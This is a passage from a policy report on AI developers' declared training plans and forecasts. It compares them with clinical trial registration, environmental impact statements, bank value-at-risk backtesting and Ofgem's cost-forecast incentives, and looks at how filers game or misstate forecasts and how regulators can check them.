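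Ding (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*. Ding considers a laboratory that finds verifiable evidence that a model is dangerous and must decide whether to warn the public. A warning helps people defend themselves, but a rival may infer from it that the laboratory is ahead, since advanced projects produce more evidence of danger, and may then speed up. Advanced laboratories lose most from this, so they withhold warnings more often.

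An example with Ding's formulas shows the mechanism. Suppose 60% of laboratories with such evidence are advanced, and the rival speeds up only if it thinks the sender is at least 50% likely to be advanced. If the rival speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses 2 units and any other laboratory loses 1. A warning is worth 2 units to the sender, and the burden of preparing one is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 5 units. Advanced laboratories then warn 20% of the time and the others 30%, and the rival speeds up after half of all warnings.

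If a subsidy raises the value of a warning to 2.5 units, those rates improve to 25% and 37.5%, but the rival now speeds up after 62.5% of warnings. The overall chance that a dangerous finding leads to a faster race rises from 12% to almost 19%. Ding finds that adding a confidential channel can sharply reduce the rival's response to each public warning. Without subsidies, the public warnings still do more good than harm if the only reason to give them is to avoid a shared accident.

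Some evidence suggests that rivals respond to news of this kind. Ding cites OpenAI's own account of starting a project on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. Ding also considers Anthropic's public warning in April 2026 about the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, but can't tell from public records whether it changed OpenAI's release schedule. A declared plan would probably reveal more than such a warning, because it would list the model's expected abilities and arrive months earlier.

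Belfield argues that filings should be published. Schools, universities and job centres, not just governments, could then prepare for a new model, and readers could compare companies that file clearly with those that file vaguely. That comparison would discourage vague filings, but a confidential system would lose it unless officials published their own judgement of each filing. Belfield also hopes that companies would compete to announce better testing. Publishing the testers' names and the number of weeks they are given would reveal little extra, since companies usually publish such details after training anyway.

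Publication can also be delayed. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving sensitive details about a company's internal models to auditors and regulators first, then a version to the public after a short delay. For computing budgets, they suggest summaries that hide the exact allocation. The risk-modelling workshop favoured several tiers of disclosure, with general findings for a wide audience and detailed scenarios for trusted technical bodies. For a declared plan, this might mean giving the regulator the complete filing before the run, publishing a hash the same day, and publishing the forecasts once the model is on sale and competitors can test it. If the company never releases the model, the regulator would need another date for publication.

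An independent reviewer can fill part of the gap in the meantime. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic provided a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions, and METR tried to mark each conclusion that relied on evidence the public couldn't see. Readers of such a review learn which claims they must take on trust, which is more than they learn from a secret filing. But METR had this access because Anthropic agreed, and a developer with something to hide has the least reason to agree.

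## Other regulators that compare plans with outcomes

Nobody has required training filings long enough to show which of these tricks developers would use. But medical researchers, banks, energy network companies and the agencies responsible for dams and highways have had to state in advance what they would do or what they expected. Outsiders have since compared many of those statements with the results. In each field, the people writing the statements also had something to gain from how they wrote them.

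### Clinical trials

A trial of a heart drug can measure deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and dozens of other things. Researchers who choose their measure after seeing the results have a good chance of finding one that makes the drug look useful. If they judge a useless drug on twelve independent measures, each with a 2.5% chance of showing a statistically significant benefit by luck, the chance of at least one such result is 26% (1 − 0.975¹²).

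Registration is supposed to take away this choice. The researchers enter the trial in a public, time-stamped register and name its primary outcome, the measure that will decide whether the treatment worked, along with any secondary outcomes. A 1997 US law created the best-known register, ClinicalTrials.gov. Since 2005, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors has required trials to be registered before the first patient enrols if they are to be published in its members' journals. The researchers declare how they will measure the treatment's effect, but they don't have to predict how large it will be.

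Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, studied 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had registered in advance, and 17 of them found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. All 25 trials published from 2000 on had registered in advance, and only 2 of them found such a benefit.

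Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. If researchers had been able to choose their measure after the trial, 12 to 14 of the 25 (48 to 56%) could have reported a success, close to the 57% of the earlier period.

This is suggestive, but Kaplan and Irvin warn that it doesn't prove registration caused the change. They could rule out some other explanations, such as later trials being more likely to compare a drug with an existing treatment instead of a placebo. But they could not rule out that ordinary heart care had improved so much that new treatments had less to add. Registration also began at about the same time across the sample, so there were no unregistered trials from the later period to compare. And 8% may be unusually low. Of the 120 very large trials covered in *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, 33 (about 28%)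 had a significant result in favour of the treatment on the primary outcome.

Registration can restrain researchers only if somebody compares the register with the published article. For most trials, journal editors and reviewers are responsible for doing this. Mathieu and colleagues (2009) checked 323 trials published in 2008 in three areas of medicine. Only 147 had registered a clear primary outcome before the trial ended, and in 46 of those the published outcome differed in some way from the registered one. Mathieu and colleagues could determine what the change favoured in 23 cases, and in 19 of them it favoured a statistically significant result.

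In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) tried to correct such changes as they happened. For six weeks in late 2015, they checked every trial in five leading medical journals, 67 in all, against its protocol or register entry. All five journals endorsed a reporting standard called CONSORT, which allows researchers to change an outcome if they say so and give a reason. Articles on 58 of the 67 trials broke the standard. The researchers declared only 14% of the outcomes they added, leaving an average of more than five undeclared additions per article.

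Goldacre and colleagues wrote to the journals about all 58. The five journals published 23 of the letters, and two of them rejected every letter they received. One editorial team replied that it used its own judgement about which outcomes to report, and another suggested that switching outcomes was acceptable if it left the main results unchanged.

The comparison was quick and reliable. Each trial took between one and seven hours to check, and the team later learned of just two mistakes among the 756 discrepancies it had recorded. An official could probably compare an AI filing with test results about as easily if both named the same tests. But the team had no power to act on the discrepancies it found. Medical researchers were free under CONSORT to change their plans as long as they reported the changes, and they mostly didn't report them, since little happened when they didn't. This counts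 against a rule that gives AI developers the same freedom.

Trial registration is most like a declared plan in how it handles choices made after the result is known. The hypothetical developer measured 58% under its own conditions, while outside testers measured 71%. A register entry would have fixed the tasks, tools and number of attempts beforehand, which would have been useful even without the forecast of 55%.

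The comparison with drug trials is weaker because a model, unlike a drug, keeps changing between tests. A developer also has no equivalent of a trial's randomly chosen control group, which shows what would have happened without the drug. If a score rises from 58% to 71%, finding out whether the model or the test improved takes further work.

### Environmental impact statements

The US National Environmental Policy Act, signed in January 1970, requires federal agencies to write an environmental impact statement before a major project that would significantly affect the environment. The agency describes the effects it expects, the alternatives it considered and the precautions it will take. It publishes a draft and must consider public comments. In the first decade, 75 agencies wrote 10,475 statements.

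Checking the predictions after construction is much rarer. *Monitoring and Post-auditing in Environmental Impact Assessment* (Dipper, 1998) found that it was not widespread. Most evidence on the accuracy of environmental impact statements comes from academic audits.

Paul Culhane and a research team carried out one of the most thorough audits, which he describes in Environment Canada's *Audit and Evaluation in Environmental Assessment and Management* (1987). They read the environmental impact statements for 29 American projects, including nuclear plants, dams, highways and housing, and found 1,105 forecasts. Fewer than a quarter gave a number, 11% said there would be no effect, and 65% were purely verbal. Only one forecast gave a numerical probability.

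The team then looked for evidence of what had happened in 239 cases:

| What happened | Forecasts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The result was close to the forecast | 65 | 27% |
| The result fell within the range of a vague forecast | 64 | 27% |
| The effect was clearly larger or smaller than forecast | 35 | 15% |
| The result was inconsistent with the forecast | 15 | 6% |
| Other cases, such as disputed effects or no clear change | 60 | 25% |

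A forecast for an apartment development in St. Paul, Minnesota, was too vague to be proved wrong. It said that local schools had "sufficient capacity" for the extra pupils, which neither a fall in enrolment nor a doubling would have disproved. Auditors decided that another forecast, about a proposed wilderness area in Grand Teton National Park, was basically right but legally wrong. The Park Service was managing the land exactly as if it were an official wilderness, but Congress had never designated it as one. OpenAI's goal of an automated research intern had a similar weakness.

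Precise statements could be badly wrong. A 1977 statement for a housing estate in Virginia said there was "no possibility" that bullets would overshoot a nearby firing range. In April 1983, military police fired a few dozen stray bullets into the houses and yards. In Massachusetts, the US Army Corps of Engineers deepened a harbour channel so that larger tankers could use it. Visits by such ships fell from 30–50 a year to 15–25 because the power station that received most of them had closed. The channel itself worked, so an official who saw only the shipping figures would have misjudged the engineers.

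Agencies did much better when they forecast their own actions. Of the 35 promised precautions the team examined, 22 (63%) closely matched the forecast, compared with 43 of the 204 other forecasts (21%). AI developers' promises about procedure are likewise more reliable than their forecasts of test scores.

Other audits support the general picture, though their accuracy rates depend on which predictions they count. *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects* (2000) covers 865 predictions from 28 British projects. The auditors could test only 488 of them and judged 79% of those accurate or nearly accurate. Part of the gap between this figure and Culhane's 27% arises because Culhane kept vague forecasts in the total. Without them, his figure rises to 37% (65 of 175). Counting all 865 predictions would lower the British figure to 44%.

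Buckley's 1991 audit of Australian environmental impact statements covered only numerical predictions that he could compare with monitoring data, which excluded most predictions. He scored accuracy as a ratio, so 50% means the actual effect was half or twice the predicted one. Accuracy averaged 44% overall, but 33% where the damage was worse than predicted and 53% elsewhere.

Some of the vagueness may come from a wish to look competent. EIANZ, the professional body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, says authors tend to avoid stating uncertainty, partly because they want to appear confident and avoid challenge. An AI developer defending an expensive training run would have the same motive.

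People who work on these statements disagree about how much the vagueness matters. Peter Duinker, whose paper appears in the same conference volume as Culhane's, thought a forecast was "better quantitative and wrong than qualitative and untestable". Culhane thought the school forecast was perfectly sensible. In his view, Congress had wanted agencies to think about consequences and expose their plans to public criticism, and they can do both without numbers. He has a point about the law's purpose, but a regulator that wants to score an AI developer's forecasts still needs testable ones.

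Of the four regimes, impact statements most resemble the filings that many AI proposals describe. Both are long prose documents written by people who want their projects to go ahead. But the outcomes that impact statements predict, such as changes in fish stocks and school rolls, take years to appear and have many causes, whereas testers can try a finished model within days and repeat the test. AI developers therefore have less excuse for filing untestable predictions, at least about test scores.

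### Banks' trading losses

A bank that trades shares, bonds and currencies must hold capital, money from its owners that can absorb losses. Since the late 1990s, rules from the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, have let banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they need for trading, if their supervisor approves. Each day the model calculates value-at-risk, a loss that the bank should expect to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred.

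The bank compares each day's figure with what it really gained or lost and reports the comparison to its supervisor. A day with a loss above the figure is an exception. The number of exceptions in 250 trading days, about a year, puts the model into one of three zones. Under the original rules, the bank multiplied its average value-at-risk by three to get its capital requirement, and exceptions raised the multiplier:

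| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Chance for a sound model | Chance if exceptions are twice as likely as claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3 | 89.2% | 43.9% |
| 5 to 9 | Yellow | 3.4 to 3.85 | 10.8% | 53.1% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4 | 0.03% | 3.0% |

The chances follow from the binomial formula. If each day independently has a 1% chance of an exception, the probability of exactly k exceptions is

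C(250, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. Adding up the results for k from 0 to 4 gives 89.2%. A sound model therefore leaves the green zone about one year in nine, and over ten separate years it has a 68% chance of doing so at least once. Meanwhile, a model that understates the danger enough to double the exceptions still comes out green 44% of the time. This is with 250 forecasts a year, far more than any AI developer could make about separate training runs.

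In its 1996 rules, the Basel Committee planned for this uncertainty by asking supervisors to find out why the exceptions happened. It suggested four kinds of cause: the bank's systems failed to capture its positions; the model was not precise enough; the bank was unlucky or markets moved unexpectedly; or traders changed their positions after the model had run. The first three resemble causes of error in AI forecasts, and the fourth resembles a developer changing its post-training after filing. Supervisors can account for trading changes by asking what the bank would have gained or lost if it had kept its positions fixed. An AI regulator could similarly ask for a test of the model as it stood when the declared training ended, before any unplanned additions.

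When banks' forecasts all fail at once, supervisors may decide not to penalize any of them. In 2020, when the Covid-19 pandemic caused violent market movements, British and European authorities let banks disregard or offset some of their exceptions. That seems fair, since the banks were mostly not at fault, but it means the penalty can disappear during the events that the capital is meant to cover.

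Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008) collected daily figures from the annual reports of Canada's six largest commercial banks. Over 7,354 trading days, sound models would have produced about 74 exceptions, or days when losses exceeded the bank's risk estimate, but the banks had only two. They were overstating their risk by between 19 and 79%, depending on the bank. The paper attributes this to extreme caution and to models that underestimated how far losses in one part of a bank tend to be offset elsewhere.

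Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) found the reverse at large banks under financial pressure, over a period that included the 2008 crisis. When a bank's capital fell, it had substantially more exceptions the next quarter, which suggests that it had been reporting too little risk. The problem was worse when the whole financial system was in trouble and at banks with bigger trading businesses.

These findings are compatible. The Canadian figures come mostly from years when the banks had enough capital to be cautious and wanted to avoid awkward questions from supervisors. A bank that is short of capital benefits more from a low estimate, which reduces the capital it needs. The same forecaster can overstate a danger in one year and understate it in another, so a regulator can't measure a company's bias once and keep applying the same correction. An AI developer might overstate the danger in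 its forecasts while it leads the market and understate it when a rival is about to overtake it.

The penalties in the original rules were also too weak on their own to stop a large understatement. Suppose gains and losses follow a bell curve and an honest bank would report a value-at-risk of 1, for a capital requirement of 3. If the bank reports 0.8, it should expect about eight exceptions a year and a multiplier of 3.75, which brings the requirement back to 3. If it reports 0.5, it should expect about 31 exceptions, far into the red zone, but the multiplier stops at 4. The bank then needs capital of only 2, a third less than if it had reported honestly. Its requirement is even lower in the months before the exceptions add up. The main obstacle to such an understatement is the supervisor's power to reject the model.

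In January 2012, a new model at JPMorgan quickly cut the reported value-at-risk of one trading unit from $132 million to $66 million, according to the US Senate's investigation. The unit lost more than $6 billion that year in the London Whale affair.

A simple outside forecast can help a supervisor judge whether a bank's own model predicts any better. Berkowitz and O'Brien (2002) compared the forecasts of six large US banks with those of a basic statistical model that used only each bank's past gains and losses. The banks knew their own positions in detail, yet their forecasts did no better. Chan's proposed control group for AI developers works on the same principle.

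Bank forecasts resemble capability forecasts in that a company uses private knowledge to estimate a danger and has higher costs if it reports a greater danger. The most important difference is that a bank gets a new result every day, measured in money, from a fairly stable business. Even so, it is hard to estimate the size of a once-in-a-generation loss from 250 ordinary days. For that reason, the Basel Committee later based capital requirements for trading on the average loss across the worst days, although it kept the three zones for checking models.

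### The forecast costs of energy networks

The companies that run Britain's power lines and gas pipes are local monopolies, so the regulator Ofgem limits what they can charge. Before each price control, which lasts five or eight years, each company files a business plan that forecasts its spending. The company knows far more than Ofgem about what the work will cost. If Ofgem let each company charge enough to cover its forecast, every company would forecast too much and keep the difference.

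In its 2004 review of electricity distributors, Ofgem introduced a scheme that it later called the information quality incentive. Ofgem and its consultants made their own estimate of each company's costs. The ratio of the company's forecast to this estimate determined its spending allowance, its share of any saving or overspend, and a fixed payment or deduction.

The table uses a simplified version with figures close to the originals. The benchmark is £100 million, and all amounts except the shares are in millions of pounds.

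| | Company forecasts 100 | Company forecasts 120 | Company forecasts 140 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed spending | 105 | 110 | 115 |
| Company's share of a saving or overspend | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Fixed payment | +2.5 | +0.5 | −2.5 |
| Company's result if it spends 100 | **+4.5** | +3.5 | +0.5 |
| Company's result if it spends 120 | −3.5 | **−2.5** | −3.5 |
| Company's result if it spends 140 | −11.5 | −8.5 | **−7.5** |

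Suppose a company expects to spend 120. If it forecasts 120, Ofgem allows it 110, so it overspends by 10. It bears 30% of the overspend and receives a fixed payment of 0.5, for a net result of −2.5. If it forecasts 100 to look efficient, it receives a larger fixed payment but bears 40% of an overspend of 15, for a net result of −3.5. If it forecasts 140, Ofgem allows it more but deducts 2.5, and the net result is again −3.5. At every spending level in Ofgem's table, a company does best by forecasting what it expects to spend.

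A company that misreports loses 0.0025 times the square of the gap between its forecast and its expected cost. A gap of 20 costs it £1 million and a gap of 40 costs it £4 million. The Brier score penalises misreports in the same way. A company that is unsure of its costs does best by filing the average of its possible costs. It still gains from keeping its costs down, because the best result in each row gets worse as costs rise.

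This depends on a benchmark that the company can't influence. Suppose a company that needs £100 million persuades Ofgem's consultants that the work should cost £110 million. If the schedule continues the same pattern below a ratio of 100, the company now earns about £9.2 million for an honest forecast instead of £4.5 million. It has no reason to lie in its forecast, but it has a strong reason to mislead the people who set the benchmark. Ofgem also relied partly on companies' own reports of their costs and compared companies with one another, so if several exaggerated, they could raise the benchmark for all of them.

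It is hard to tell whether the scheme improved the forecasts, because Ofgem applied it to all the companies in a sector and left none for comparison. In the price controls that began in 2013, gas and transmission companies spent well below their allowances. They may have worked efficiently, put off some of the work or exaggerated their needs at the start. Audited accounts show how much a company spent, but not why. A regulator would have the same difficulty explaining why a developer's model scored below its forecast.

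Ofgem dropped the scheme for the controls that began in 2021 because it considered it complicated and doubted that it had improved companies' plans enough. It then sorted costs by how confidently it could estimate them without relying on the company. A company kept or bore up to half of the difference between allowed and actual spending on costs that Ofgem could estimate well, and as little as 15% on the rest. Ofgem also rewarded or penalized companies separately for the quality of their plans, by up to about 2% of spending. The change suggests that a clever formula can't replace independent knowledge of the subject. In AI training, a regulator has that knowledge about computation, some about pretraining loss, and very little about dangerous abilities.

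Still, an AI regulator could borrow one feature of the menu, which is that the company's choice reveals part of what it believes. Suppose the invented developer has two options for its post-training. Under the first, it pays $10 million for continuous outside supervision and may train without interruption. Under the second, it pays nothing upfront but must halt for two weeks if an outside test shows a score above 65%, which would cost about $67 million in idle chips. The second option is cheaper on average if the chance of passing 65% is below about 15% (10 ÷ 67). A developer that honestly expects a score between 45 and 65%, with a 10% chance of exceeding that range, would choose the second. One that privately puts the chance at 30% would pay for the supervision, whatever it had written in its filing.

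This works only if outsiders run the test. A company with other uses for its chips would also lose less than $67 million from a halt, and might choose the second option even when it expected trouble.

### How training runs compare

| Regime | Repeated forecasts | How measurable the outcome is | Who compares | Cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical trials | One entry per trial, across thousands of trials | High once the outcome is defined | Journals in principle, volunteers in practice | Patients take treatments that don't work, until better trials appear |
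| Environmental statements | Many per project, but few projects are alike | Often low | Mostly academics | Local damage, sometimes permanent |
| Bank trading | About 250 a year for each bank | Very high | The bank reports, a supervisor checks | More capital for the bank; in a crisis, losses for the public |
| Energy networks | One plan every five to eight years | High for spending, low for its causes | Ofgem, with its own benchmark | Customers pay too much |
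| AI training | A few large runs a year for each developer | High for computation and loss, lower for test scores, low for danger | Mostly the developer at present | Anything from a wasted run to irreversible harm |

Frequent forecasts made bias easier to catch but did not prevent it. Pérignon and colleagues had thousands of days of data, which allowed them to show that the Canadian banks overstated their risk. A regulator could make up for AI developers' shorter records by pooling filings across the industry. Suppose five developers each make three large runs a year and file one 80% range for each run. After two years there are 30 results, and if the forecasts are honest, about three should fall above their ranges. The chance of eight or more doing so by luck is under 1%. This calculation assumes the results are independent, though, and a surprise shared by the whole industry could push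 eight results above their ranges even if every company forecast honestly.

How easily a plan can be checked against its outcome depends a good deal on the form. Trial researchers had to name an outcome, and an outsider could check an article against it in an afternoon. People writing impact statements could word their forecasts however they liked, and Culhane's team spent much of its effort working out what those forecasts meant. The people who drafted the forms had more control over this than the scientists did, since a drug's effect on survival is no easier to predict than the number of pupils in a school.

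The independence of the checker seems to matter at least as much. Journals that had published an article were reluctant to print letters disputing it, and Ofgem's formula was only as reliable as its separate estimate of costs. Carpenter and Ezell point out that in drug approval the regulator sees trial results at about the same time as the company, and that companies try to behave well in front of it because their profits depend on future approvals. Under any licensing system, a leading AI developer would also expect to need approval for its next model, which would give the regulator some influence even if fines were small.

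Training runs compare worst on how much harm an error can do. The bank and utility rules were written for errors that a regulator can tolerate many times. A bank's supervisor can let an exception happen, count it and adjust the multiplier, because a single bad day rarely ruins a bank. Energy customers who have paid too much can get some of it back in the next price control. If the forecast for an AI model is wrong about a dangerous ability and somebody steals the weights, no later correction helps. Staged nuclear licensing and the phases of a drug trial address this kind of error by starting the dangerous part in small steps.
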